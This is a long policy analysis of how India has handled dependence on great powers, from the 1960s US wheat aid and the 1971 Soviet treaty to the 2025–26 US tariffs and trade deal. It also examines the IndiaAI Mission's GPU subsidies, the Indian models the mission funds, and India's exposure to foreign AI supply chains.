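President Lyndon Johnson refused to renew the long-term agreement and released the wheat in small batches, a method that became known as the "short tether". He wanted India to invest more in farming, use more fertiliser and let foreign companies make it. C. Subramaniam, India's agriculture minister, accepted most of this at a meeting in Rome in November 1965, partly because he wanted the same reforms. In June 1966 India devalued the rupee by more than a third, as the World Bank and Washington had urged. Johnson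 also resented Indian criticism of the Vietnam War. In July Indira Gandhi joined Soviet leaders in calling for an end to the American bombing, and further delays to the wheat followed.

India did what Johnson wanted on farming but not on Vietnam. Its farmers planted high-yielding wheat that an American-funded programme had bred in Mexico, and the harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. India stopped taking concessional American wheat at the end of 1971, after some fifteen years. Poor harvests forced it to buy from abroad again within two years, but by then it depended less on any one seller. India had ended its dependence on American wheat by growing more of its own, though the United States had both helped and pushed it to do so.

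### The 1971 treaty and Article IX

In March 1971 Pakistan's army began a violent crackdown in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, and about ten million refugees fled to India. The Indian government prepared for a war in which China might help Pakistan. That July Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser, flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing, and Indian leaders concluded that they could not count on Washington against China. India had not acted on a treaty the Soviet Union proposed in 1969, but now wanted one quickly. The two governments signed the *Treaty of Peace, Friendship and Cooperation* (1971, text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs) on 9 August.

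In Article IX, which contains the security promise, each side pledged not to assist any third country in armed conflict with the other. If anyone attacked or threatened either of them, they "shall immediately enter into mutual consultations" to remove the threat and take "appropriate effective measures" for their peace and security. India had insisted on adding this paragraph to the Soviet draft, according to the history *Soviet-Indian Friendship Treaty, 1971-1984*. The Indian columnist G. K. Reddy thought the ban on assisting third countries was meant to stop Moscow from placating Pakistan, which had recently been buying Soviet arms.

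A duty to consult is much weaker than a duty to fight. The CIA study *Soviet Treaty-Making in the Third World* compared India's treaty with Moscow to those signed by Egypt and Iraq. It found no equivalent in the Indian treaty to their language on military help, and reported that Soviet officials privately ranked India's commitments to them among the least binding. India did accept some limits. Article VIII, as Mainstream Weekly notes, barred each country from any military alliance directed against the other. India wasn't planning such an alliance, so this restricted it little at the time.

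When war came in December, the Soviet Union vetoed ceasefire resolutions in the Security Council while Indian troops advanced, and the Soviet navy followed an American carrier group that Nixon had sent towards the Bay of Bengal. China stayed out, but it is hard to know whether it would have intervened without the treaty, since the Himalayan passes were filling with snow. The Tribune argues that India needed a Soviet assurance, even if that "superficially impaired" non-alignment.

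India faced more of the drawbacks later. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, it abstained on the United Nations resolution calling for their withdrawal and avoided condemning Moscow in public. But it also refused to join Leonid Brezhnev's proposed Asian security system or to give the Soviet navy a base. In 1993, a treaty with Russia that had weaker security language replaced the 1971 treaty. India's reliance on Russian weapons has lasted much longer. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, Russia supplied 72 per cent of India's arms imports in 2010–14 and still supplied 36 per cent in 2020–24.

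### Four agreements and the Quad

After the Cold War, India wanted American technology and, increasingly, American information about China. The United States usually shares these only with countries that sign a standard set of military agreements. India took eighteen years to sign four of these agreements.

| Year | Agreement | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | General Security of Military Information Agreement | Sharing classified military information under agreed rules for protecting it |
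| 2016 | Logistics Exchange Memorandum of Agreement | Refuelling, repairs and supplies at each other's bases, for payment |
| 2018 | Communications Compatibility and Security Agreement | Encrypted American communications equipment on Indian ships and aircraft |
| 2020 | Basic Exchange and Cooperation Agreement | Sharing maps and satellite data, which help with navigation and the targeting of missiles |

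Manmohan Singh's government put off signing three military agreements with the United States, on logistics, encrypted communications and geospatial data, for years because some ministers feared the agreements would look like an alliance. Modi's government signed versions written for India. None of them obliges either country to defend the other, and the logistics agreement creates no bases and lets India refuse requests. But India accepted American rules for guarding the encrypted equipment and a growing dependence on American data.

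These agreements were useful in June 2020, when Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a clash on the disputed border in Ladakh. India leased two American surveillance drones, and the United States supplied intelligence and cold-weather clothing, though nobody expected it to send troops.

The Quad is looser still. Its four members first met as a group in 2007, let it lapse, and revived it in 2017 as China became more assertive. They hold naval exercises and cooperate in areas such as vaccines, ports and minerals, but have no treaty or duty to defend one another. India therefore gave up little by joining, though it irritated Beijing. India was due to host the group's leaders in 2025, but the summit did not take place that year because Indian relations with Washington had soured.

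### Russian missiles and Russian oil

India kept buying Russian arms throughout this period. In October 2018, a month after signing the communications agreement with Washington, it ordered five units of the S-400, a long-range Russian system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, for about $5.4 billion. It wanted protection against both China and Pakistan. Under a 2017 American law, anyone making large purchases of Russian arms risked sanctions. The United States used the law against China and, in 2020, against Turkey for buying the same system, but it did not punish India. Turkey's membership in NATO, the American-led alliance, did not protect it, and India's importance as a counterweight to China seems to have mattered more.

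Three of the five S-400 air defence units India ordered from Russia had arrived by May 2025, when India used them against Pakistan. The war in Ukraine delayed the other two, which shows that Russia's wars can interrupt its deliveries.

India's dependence on Russian oil was newer. Russia supplied about 2 per cent of India's crude before invading Ukraine in 2022, then offered large discounts and became India's biggest supplier within about a year. India sought only a good price and made no formal concessions. President Joe Biden's administration tolerated the trade, partly because it kept world prices down, but Donald Trump's did not.

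### The break of 2025

Trump and Modi began trade talks in February 2025, and they first fell out over Pakistan. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there on 7 May, and four days of fighting followed. Trump announced the ceasefire on 10 May before either government did. He repeatedly said afterwards that he had stopped the war by threatening to cut off trade. Indian officials replied that the two armies had agreed to the ceasefire directly and that trade had never come up. Pakistan nominated Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize, but Modi could hardly have accepted his claim, because India has rejected outside mediation with Pakistan for decades.

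Trump then imposed a 25 per cent "reciprocal" tariff on Indian goods and, from 27 August, another 25 per cent as a penalty for buying Russian oil (Thompson Hine, *President Trump lowers IEEPA based tariffs on India*, 2026). The combined 50 per cent was among the highest American rates on any country. China bought more Russian oil but faced no such penalty.

India called the penalty unjustified but did not retaliate. Modi visited China in late August 2025 for the first time in seven years, Vladimir Putin came to New Delhi in December, and India concluded trade negotiations with the European Union in January 2026. India also signed a new ten-year defence framework with the United States in October 2025, while the full tariffs were in force. Chatham House's *Despite reset in India–US relations, New Delhi retains commitment to strategic hedging* (2026) found that Moscow remained a key partner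 even as India reduced its dependence on Russian weapons.

### The deal of February 2026

S&P Global's *US, India reach trade deal* (2026) reports that Trump announced an agreement on 2 February 2026 and said India would cut its trade barriers to zero, buy more than $500 billion of American goods and stop buying Russian oil. The terms the two governments published four days later in the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) were narrower.

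India agreed to cut or eliminate tariffs on all American industrial goods and many farm products, including soybean oil, nuts, fruit and wine. It also agreed to end restrictive import licensing for American computing and communications equipment, to work with Washington on export controls and investment screening, and to act against the "non-market policies of third parties", which can only mean China. In return, the United States would lower its tariff on Indian goods to 18 per cent, with lower rates to follow for generic medicines, gems and aircraft parts. Both sides promised much more trade in GPUs. Two weeks later, India joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains.

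India conceded less than Trump had said. It only "intends" to spend the $500 billion, over five years. That would be about $100 billion a year, more than double US goods exports to India in 2024. The joint statement does not mention Russian oil, and its list of farm products does not name dairy, wheat or rice, the most sensitive goods in Indian politics, though the list ends with unspecified "additional products". Either country may change its commitments if the other changes its tariffs.

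In a separate White House order on the same day, *Modifying Duties to Address Threats to the United States* (2026), Trump declared that India had "committed to stop directly or indirectly importing" Russian oil. He ended the 25 per cent penalty and told officials to monitor Indian purchases and advise on restoring it if they resumed. India never confirmed the commitment. The Wire reported that Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri gave a parliamentary panel no clear answer and said that India was keeping to the trade agreement. A week later, according to The Wire's *India has committed to stop buying additional Russian oil*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio claimed only that India had promised to stop buying "additional" Russian oil, which could allow it to keep buying at its existing level.

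The statements left it unclear what India had promised in February about Russian oil, but India kept buying it. In early March, with war in the Middle East disrupting oil supplies, Washington gave Indian refiners a 30-day waiver from its sanctions on Russian oil. DW quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "we have given them permission". The Wire's *Trump Administration 'Allows' India to Buy Russian Oil for 30 Days* (2026) reports that opposition politicians called this a humiliation. India's imports of Russian crude reached about 2.8 million barrels a day in July, roughly half of its normal imports from all countries, before falling to 1.65 million in November, according to data from the firm Kpler in IANS's *India's Russian oil imports fall as refiners diversify sourcing* (2026). Kpler attributed the fall to recovering Middle Eastern supplies, smaller discounts and high freight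 costs. Russia was still India's largest supplier.

### Where the trade agreement stands

The interim agreement was still unsigned in late November 2026. Two weeks after the joint statement, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the reciprocal tariffs did not authorise them. Trump had used the same law for the oil penalty, so the ruling also weakened his threat to reimpose the penalty under that law. His administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs after an investigation into another country's unfair practices.

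In July the United States put a 10 per cent duty, down from a proposed 12.5 per cent, on Indian goods over the enforcement of bans on products of forced labour, according to IANS's *India in lower tariff tier in US Section 301 measures* (2026). Mukherji's *Washington offers India a tariff olive branch* (2026) explained that India had escaped the higher rate by changing its policy in time, but American demands and Russian oil still held up the wider deal.

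On 18 November Commerce Secretary Rajesh Agrawal said that negotiators had more or less finalised every aspect of the deal, but that India could not sign until Washington had its new tariff rules in place (WebIndia123, *India-US trade deal signing awaits new US tariff framework, says Commerce Secretary*, 2026). Within days the United States proposed a tariff of up to 25 per cent on the ground that India subsidises more manufacturing than the market needs. The rate could fall to 17 per cent if India signs a trade agreement. Comments are due on 5 January 2027 and hearings begin on 25 January (Dey, *U.S. tariff lever to push trade talks*, 2026). India's commerce ministry denied that India had such excess capacity and wanted to settle the matter within the trade talks (IANS, *No 'structural excess capacity' in any sector, trade talks on*, 2026).

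In its complaint, the United States names Make in India and the accompanying production subsidies. These are the Indian government's main tools for reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, so Washington is now using access to the American market to pressure India over its attempts to build at home.

### Tellis's argument and the replies

In *India's Great-Power Delusions*, published in Foreign Affairs just before the tariffs arrived, Tellis made the sharpest recent case against India's approach. He argued from five premises that the strategy works against India's own ambitions.

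**India will remain much weaker than China.** India has grown well since 1991, but China grew faster for longer and has an economy more than four times as large. Lisa Curtis, who handled South Asia in Trump's first White House, agreed in Foreign Affairs. She wrote that hopes of a multipolar order, with power spread among several states, might have made sense 25 years ago, but that China had since widened the gap. This premise is the best supported of the five.

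**The world is heading for two leading powers, not many.** Tellis developed this point in a longer Carnegie paper, *Multipolar Dreams, Bipolar Realities* (2025), and expected India to gain prominence without equal influence. The writer Dhruva Jaishankar, a son of the external affairs minister, replied in *The Nimble Power* (2025) that Tellis had mischaracterised what India wants and left out much of what its governments have done. He may be right about Indian policy, but that does not make India stronger. If two powers dominate, India will have fewer suppliers and partners to play off against one another.

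**India can hold off China only with American support.** Lakshmi Puri, a former Indian diplomat, answered in The Sunday Guardian's *India's strategic will and a multipolar future* that Modi had built deep partnerships with the West while keeping others with Russia and the Gulf states. But Russia now depends heavily on Chinese trade and probably would not side with India against Beijing. India already relies on American intelligence, so the disagreement is over how much more support it needs and what it should give in return.

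**India risks losing American support by courting America's adversaries.** Foreign Affairs summarised Tellis's essay as a warning about the danger of doubting American leadership while seeking out America's rivals. The oil penalty came within weeks of the essay and seems to support his argument. But Trump was himself seeking agreements with Moscow and Beijing, and he put tariffs on American allies too. Japan and South Korea got a rate of 15 per cent, far below India's 50, but only after promising hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Their alliances may have helped them get better terms, but did not exempt them from his demands.

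**India's domestic politics weaken this strategy further.** Tellis thought that Hindu nationalism was dividing the country and eroding the liberal democracy that had made Americans want to help India. This is a plausible long-run worry, but Trump's quarrel with India was about trade, oil and credit for a ceasefire, and had little to do with democracy.

In *What Kind of Great Power Will India Be?* (2025), an exchange with Jaishankar and colleagues, Nirupama Rao called India a "liminal power", one on the threshold between two conditions. The India Forum's *What Good is Great Power Status for India?* (2025) made the more radical objection that India need not want to be a great power, because the drawbacks of that status would probably outweigh the benefits. If so, Tellis has shown that India will fall short of a goal it could drop. But India would still have a disputed border with China, which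 is the part of the argument that matters most for its security.

Tellis is probably right that India cannot balance China alone and overestimates how much it would gain from a multipolar world. His remedy is less convincing because it depends on a reliable American partner. In 2025 the United States doubled its tariffs on India within a month, while still asking for India's help against China.

### What avoiding alliances has and has not prevented

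India has kept out of other countries' wars. In 2003 the United States asked it for a division of troops for Iraq, and Vajpayee's government declined. France and Germany refused that year too, despite being American allies, but India had no alliance treaty to argue about. It has also avoided hosting permanent foreign bases and remained free to change suppliers. It bought Soviet arms after the United States cut off arms supplies in 1965, and French, Israeli and American arms as Russia became less dependable.

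India has stayed out of alliances, but it has still depended on other countries and come under pressure from them. Johnson held back wheat, and Trump raised tariffs. India usually gave way on economic policy, where it often saw some benefit for itself, and resisted or stayed vague when the demand touched its foreign policy. It has also had no assurance of help. Kennedy and Brezhnev both helped India for reasons of their own, and Nehru learned how much help he could expect only after his army had collapsed.

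Staying out of alliances mainly protects India from being drawn into other countries' wars. It gives little protection when a stronger country controls something India needs every day. In 1966 that was wheat. The February 2026 statement included GPUs in the same bargain as tariffs and aircraft parts.

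## The IndiaAI Mission and its subsidised computing

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, nearly two years before India and the United States agreed in February 2026 to trade more GPUs. The mission, run by the electronics and information technology ministry, rents GPUs to Indian companies and researchers and pays part of the cost. It also supports Indian teams that build their own AI models. Because it is the government's main AI programme, its results are the best guide to what India could fall back on if foreign suppliers withdrew.

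### The budget and the spending

The mission has a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore, or about $1.25 billion (a crore is 10 million). The largest part, ₹4,563 crore or 44 per cent, is for computing, according to Hindustan Times' *10 FIRMS SET TO PROVIDE 14K GPUS*. The government gave the rest of the breakdown in a reply to the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024). An innovation centre that funds Indian models gets ₹1,971 crore, and start-up financing gets ₹1,943 crore. Student fellowships and training labs get ₹883 crore, AI applications for public services get ₹689 crore, and a platform for sharing datasets gets ₹200 crore. Work on safe and trusted AI gets ₹20 crore, about a fifth of the allowance for overheads.

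The mission's five-year budget is large for an Indian research programme but very small for the AI industry. *Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India*, from the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, compared the budget with the $189 billion it estimated the big technology companies had spent in 2024 alone.

The ministry has also been slow to spend the money it has. It gave the following figures, in crore rupees, to parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which published them in March 2026.

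| Financial year (April to March) | Original budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | – | – |

For 2026–27 the ministry asked for ₹2,000 crore and got half. By 9 February 2026 IndiaAI, the unit that runs the mission, had received ₹400.94 crore, according to veda.ng, a personal website that cites a parliamentary reply. That is 3.9 per cent of the outlay after nearly two of the five years. Even if the ministry spent all of its revised budget for 2025–26 and all of its budget for 2026–27, total spending by March 2027 would be about ₹1,819 crore, leaving more than four-fifths of the outlay for the last two years.

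The committee reported that the finance ministry had cut the 2025–26 budget because the electronics ministry spent so little in the first half of the year, and it asked for an explanation. Tarry Singh's *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling* (2026) attributes the low spending to the lack of a ready-made way to pay model builders in stages, which the government had to devise after announcing the mission. That is plausible, but Niranjana Menon's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (2026) found that the same ministry had also underspent on its semiconductor and computer-hardware schemes.

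*Push for more AI funds* (Das and Aryan, 2025) reported that AI infrastructure firms had asked the government to double the mission's outlay, and that a senior official said the ministry was not considering it. The government does not appear to have approved a second phase since then. It was still working within the original mission when it prepared a new round of bidding in October 2026, and in November its website still gave the original outlay (Digital India, *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*).

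### How the subsidy works

Private cloud companies own most of the chips. The government asks them to offer the chips at a low price, then pays part of the bill when an approved user rents them.

IndiaAI invited the first bids in August 2024, and 19 companies responded, the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025). Each company quoted an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest bidder for each type joined the approved list first. The others could join only by matching that price, under rules published by NeGD (2025), the ministry's e-governance division. Ten companies had proposed 18,693 chips in total. By the February 2025 deadline, they had matched the lowest price for about 14,000, according to Hindustan Times. Companies stay on the list for 36 months, which the government can extend by 12.

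The approved chips then appear on an online portal. Start-ups, small businesses, universities, researchers and government bodies can apply to use them. Akshita Singh (2026) reports in *India's AI compute race* that allocation depends on the applicant's eligibility, the hours requested and the subsidy needed, and that larger requests get extra review. For most approved projects, the state pays up to 40 per cent of the cost and the user pays the rest.

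Teams building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, may get better terms. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI*, citing an anonymous source quoted by the news site Moneycontrol, says that the government covers all their computing costs. But the article's figures for Sarvam AI, the best-known recipient, show a subsidy of only 40 per cent: ₹98.68 crore on a project cost of ₹246.71 crore, for 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to veda.ng, the allocation was for six months, which puts the project cost at about ₹138 per chip per hour, close to the lowest bid for an H100. The website also says that the subsidy may convert into a government stake of 1 to 2 per cent in Sarvam. The full subsidy may have come later or applied to other builders, but Sarvam appears to have received the ordinary rate.

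This design saves the government from buying expensive equipment that soon goes out of date. The suppliers take that risk, and the government pays only when somebody uses a chip. When few people use the chips, the government spends little, which must explain part of the underspending.

### Why ₹65 an hour is not the price of training

The government usually advertises a price of ₹65 an hour. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), from the government's press office, says that more than 38,000 high-end GPUs are available at that rate, nearly a third of the global average cost. But the government's tender table, in PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), lists more than twice that rate for the chips that companies use to train large models. The table below gives the lowest bids for renting a single chip on demand and the user's price after a 40 per cent subsidy.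 The typical uses it lists come mostly from IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*.

| Chip | Typical use | Lowest bid, ₹ per hour | After 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | Translation, running small models | 45 | 27 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | Chatbots, searching company documents | 58 | 35 |
| Nvidia L40S | Face verification, running medium models | 68 | 41 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | Satellite images, X-rays | 136 | 82 |
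| Nvidia H100 SXM | Training foundation models | 153 | 92 |
| Nvidia B200 SXM | Training image-and-text models, heavy use | 323 | 194 |

The ₹65 is an average over all these types, and it appears to be the price after the subsidy. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reported a July 2025 reply to parliament that gave the average rate as about ₹65 and the rate for an H100 as ₹92, which is 60 per cent of the ₹153 bid. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) put the average bid at nearly ₹115 after three rounds, and 60 per cent of that is ₹69, close to the official average. The advertised rate is accurate as an average, but a company training a model on H100s pays about 40 per cent more, and one using B200s pays three times the advertised rate.

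Official claims of large discounts also need care, because they depend on a high benchmark price. The first tender table, which PIB published in January 2025, listed a market price beside each bid. For a single H100 on a six-month contract, the bid was ₹139 and the market price ₹400.50. For a machine with eight H100s, the bid was again ₹139 per chip, but the market price was ₹1,283. The discount was therefore 65 per cent in the first case and 89 per cent in the second, although the user would pay the same per chip. The mission's prices are still low by any of these comparisons.

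Even subsidised computing may be too expensive for a small company. Running eight H100s for 30 days would cost about ₹5.3 lakh (₹530,000) after the subsidy, and a finished product usually takes more than one training run.

### How many chips there are and how many people use

Ministers, journalists and critics quote several different numbers for the mission's chips, and they measure different things.

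| What the number measures | Number | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chips "onboarded", meaning that suppliers have agreed to offer them | 38,231 | March 2026 |
| Chips installed | Over 17,300 of 34,333 approved | June 2025 |
| Chips committed by suppliers | 33,099 | Early 2026 |
| Chips assigned to users | 12,638 | Early 2026 |
| Chips in use | 7,418 | Early 2026 |
| Computing time sanctioned for 237 projects | 93.18 lakh GPU-hours | August 2026 |

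The count of 38,231 GPUs comes from a parliamentary reply reported in IANS's *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). It seems to include 1,050 of Google's TPUs, AI chips of a different design. ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost* includes them in the 3,850 chips of the third bidding round, and adding that round to the earlier 34,381 gives 38,231. An undated supplier list from IndiaAI gives a higher total of 45,081, including 5,548 TPUs. Yotta supplies 39 per cent of the chips on that list. Nvidia makes 82 per cent of them, and other American companies make the rest.

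The installation figure is from Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* and is now old. The government has not published the most revealing figures, which are for chips committed, assigned and used. The Economic Times obtained them from a letter that IndiaAI had sent to its suppliers, and veda.ng reproduces them. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026), which reposts the opening of the newspaper's March report, confirms the main finding that only a fifth of the chips were in use.

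ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), citing another parliamentary reply, puts the sanctioned total at 9.318 million GPU-hours. All 38,231 chips running without stopping would deliver that many hours in only about ten days. At the average bid of ₹115 an hour, the whole amount would cost about ₹107 crore. The state's 40 per cent share would be ₹43 crore, or roughly 1 per cent of the mission's computing budget.

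That total probably leaves out the model builders. Sarvam's 4,096 chips alone would provide about 18 million GPU-hours in six months, nearly twice what the government says it has approved for all 237 projects. A few companies training large models are therefore probably the pool's main users, while many more small projects use little. Of the 190 approved projects the government counted in March, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and small businesses, and 36 to academics, researchers and students.

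India's pool is also small compared with the clusters that train frontier models. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had about 200,000 Nvidia GPUs at one site in Memphis, Tennessee, five times the number in the Indian pool, and AI companies have since built larger sites. xAI can also connect its chips to train a single model, whereas India's are of 13 types and belong to 14 suppliers. The largest blocks of one type on IndiaAI's list are Yotta's 8,192 H100s and 8,192 B200s.

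### Why so many stand idle

A panellist at the February 2026 summit complained of a GPU shortage, but chips can sit idle during a shortage if they are slow to obtain or don't suit the people who want them. The Economic Times blamed the idle chips on long deployment times, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, told Akshita Singh that short contracts made it hard for start-ups to promise their customers fixed prices, and that a seven-day limit on leases was risky for anyone adapting a model. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that many of the chips suit running models better than training the largest ones. He also cited past failures at AIRAWAT, an older public AI supercomputer. Other public machines have been underused too, though less severely. BasisPoint Insight's *What the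 Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI* puts GPU use at national supercomputing facilities at about 57 per cent in 2024.

Menon notes that the government announced another 20,000 chips in February 2026, and Outlook Respawn (2026) reported a national target of 100,000 by the end of the year. By October officials were worried about demand, and one told Business Standard, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The newspaper reported that the government was likely to encourage suppliers to sell computing time at commercial rates to customers anywhere in the world, to keep the suppliers profitable until Indian demand grew.

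The government also changed the terms for the next 10,000 chips. It plans to buy five years of computing time from the successful bidders in advance and allocate it as people apply. This would move the risk of idle chips from the suppliers to the state. Running all 10,000 chips continuously for five years would provide 438 million GPU-hours, 47 times the amount sanctioned for the 237 projects. At ₹115 an hour, that would cost about ₹5,000 crore, more than the mission's entire computing budget. The government would therefore need much lower prices, only part of each chip's time, or more money.

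The officials attributed these changes to weak demand and the suppliers' need to attract investors. Before Washington restricted foreign access to frontier models in June 2026, Parliament had also approved a smaller mission budget for the year. The October tender is therefore weak evidence that India was building to resist American control, even though it came four months after the restriction.

### The models

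The mission invited proposals for Indian foundation models and had received 506 by April 2025. It chose 12 teams in the first two rounds and had selected 20 proposals by August 2026. ANI reports that these are for 12 large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and speech, and eight small language models. The builders keep the intellectual property.

Sarvam has produced the most. The government chose it in April 2025 to build an open model of 120 billion parameters. By August 2026 it had launched models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, along with a product called Indus. Tarry Singh notes that Sarvam trained both models on the mission's chips and released them openly. The company says it trained them from scratch, a step forward from Sarvam-M, its 24-billion-parameter model of 2025, which it made by further training a model from the French company Mistral.

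BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, received the largest award, ₹1,058.52 crore. According to Tarry Singh, this was about four times the next highest, though the government pays such awards in stages. The consortium has released Param2, a multilingual mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters, which needs less computation because it uses only some of them for each piece of text. A model of this size is a modest result so far for the largest award, although parameter count is a crude measure of quality.

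The other teams' results are mixed. Gnani.AI has launched a model that turns speech directly into speech, and Avataar AI has launched one that generates video. In May 2025 the government also announced a 120-billion-parameter model from Soket AI, for uses including defence and health care, and a 70-billion-parameter speech model from Gan AI. Neither was in ANI's list of launches fifteen months later.

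The quality of the models is harder to judge. The August reply, as ANI reported it, counted models, prototypes and deployments but gave no test scores. The mission's official targets are 15 to 20 models and more than 100 billion parameters, and they also set no standard of performance. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) still credited American and Chinese laboratories with the most advanced reasoning. Sarvam had 4,096 chips, about 2 per cent of the number xAI had in Memphis, so its models are unlikely to match the best.

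Indian models can be useful without matching the best. The government wants many of them to help people use public services in their own languages, by voice as well as text. A model that understands a farmer's spoken Bhojpuri could be worth having even if it cannot write advanced software. This is also a reason to test it on that task against the foreign models the farmer could use.

### What should the mission pay for?

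Takshashila's *Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India* criticises the mission for spreading its money too thinly over seven components. It compares the funding of computing and models to a venture capitalist's "spray-and-pray" approach, in which an investor backs many companies and hopes that one succeeds. Takshashila doubts that the Indian state has the administrative capacity to do so many things well, and would rather it did a few, such as building a common data platform for private companies. It would also have the government fund open-source AI projects in India and abroad, since India could use the results of either.

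Some of the mission's targets support this criticism. The mission plans to finance 1,050 start-ups from a budget of ₹1,942.5 crore, an average of ₹1.85 crore each. That could pay a small team for a year or two but would not cover the cost of training a large model.

The mission has many aims, but it has concentrated its computing on a few builders, and its money for models is less scattered than the criticism suggests. BharatGen's award equals more than half of the innovation centre's budget. Takshashila's own note of February 2026 found that over 85 per cent of the computing subsidy had gone to companies and groups building Indian models. The note put the subsidy "disbursed" at more than ₹1,100 crore, but that is far more than the whole mission had spent, so the figure must include promises of future payment.

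Hari Balaji, a consultant at the accounting firm EY, told Akshita Singh that India should concentrate its subsidised chips further, giving them to "a few deserving players", because the advantages of scale compound in frontier models. This makes sense if India aims to approach the frontier, but even the whole pool of chips would be too small for that. Giving it all to one or two companies would also leave out most of the university researchers and start-ups that the mission was set up to help.

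Nishant Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects to the priority given to computing. He argues that governments should not subsidise something that will get cheaper anyway, since the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability costs less every year and chips bought today will soon be out of date. He sees India's advantage in its languages, the 22 listed in the constitution and hundreds of others, and argues that data in these languages will not appear without public effort. Subbarao similarly says that even 50,000 H100s would not help a developer with too little text in Indian languages to train on.

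The case for spending more on data is strong. The mission gives its dataset platform less than 2 per cent of its budget, and good recordings of a little-used language would keep their value through several generations of chips. Sahdev's case against spending on computing is weaker. Until October 2026 the mission mostly subsidised the rental of computing, so suppliers bore the loss when chips aged, although the plan to buy five years of computing time in advance makes his warning more relevant. The mission's prices have also not fallen as he would expect. In March 2026 the portal's prices for the H100 and B200 matched the lowest bids from May 2025. Falling world prices also do not help a country that cannot obtain the chips.

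The best argument for funding models at all is that they insure India against losing access to foreign AI. Takshashila accepts this argument, and its paper on sovereignty calls a basic level of Indian capability in computing, data, models and applications an "essential shield" against the extreme case of losing all access. Takshashila also expects the skills gained to build up over decades. A team that has trained a 105-billion-parameter model has learned things it would not have learned from using a foreign service, and it could probably train another.

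This kind of insurance requires chips for running models as much as for training them. Kate said that more than 60 per cent of the start-ups applying to the mission already want chips for running models, so the older and smaller chips that Subbarao thought unsuitable for frontier training would be useful. But a hospital moving its patient records to an Indian model would need to know that the service would still be running next month, and a provider with a seven-day lease on its chips could not promise that.

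## Chips, data centres and models: who could cut India off

A hospital that moved its patient records to an Indian AI model would still run it on American chips. India also relies on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud computing, the rental of storage and processing over the internet (Shreya Joshi, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The US government could therefore cut off several things that Indian AI needs. Some cutoffs would cause harm within hours, others only after years, and a few are for other governments to decide.

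### Suppliers and substitutes

| Layer | Main suppliers | Who could stop supply | When it would hurt | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | United States | Within a day | A rival American model if the ban is narrow, otherwise an open-weight one |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States; European Union through sanctions | Hours or days | Indian providers such as Yotta and Zoho, with less capacity |
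| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States | Weeks, as licences and updates lapse | Free tools, for simpler chips |
| AI chips | Nvidia, using factories in Taiwan | United States, Taiwan | New projects at once, existing ones over several years | Huawei, which Indian and American rules both discourage |
| Other chip manufacture | Factories in Taiwan, South Korea and China | Taiwan, United States, China | Months, as stocks run out | Tata's factory from 2028, for older types |
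| Chip-making tools | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Netherlands, United States, Japan | Weeks or months in a working factory | Second-hand machines |
| Data centres and power | Indian builders, American servers, Chinese batteries and solar parts | United States, China | Months or years, mostly at new sites | Indian transformers and coal power |
| Open-weight models | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Google | China, France, United States, for new versions only | Slowly, as old copies fall behind | Sarvam's and other Indian models |
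| Skilled people | Indian universities; Taiwanese partners for chip factories | Taiwan, China, United States | At once in a new factory, years elsewhere | Indians returning from abroad |

The United States appears in every row. Its export rules cover many foreign products that contain American technology or are made with American equipment, so the US government can often block sales by Taiwanese or Dutch companies too.

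### How quickly a stoppage would hurt

Access to a frontier model can end in a day. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. The company suspended both for all users a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and the administration lifted the ban in less than three weeks. Anthropic's other models stayed available, The Wire reported, so Indian customers could use those or a rival American product. An order covering every American laboratory would leave them with the models they had already downloaded. TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) lists banks, telecom companies and public agencies among those exposed.

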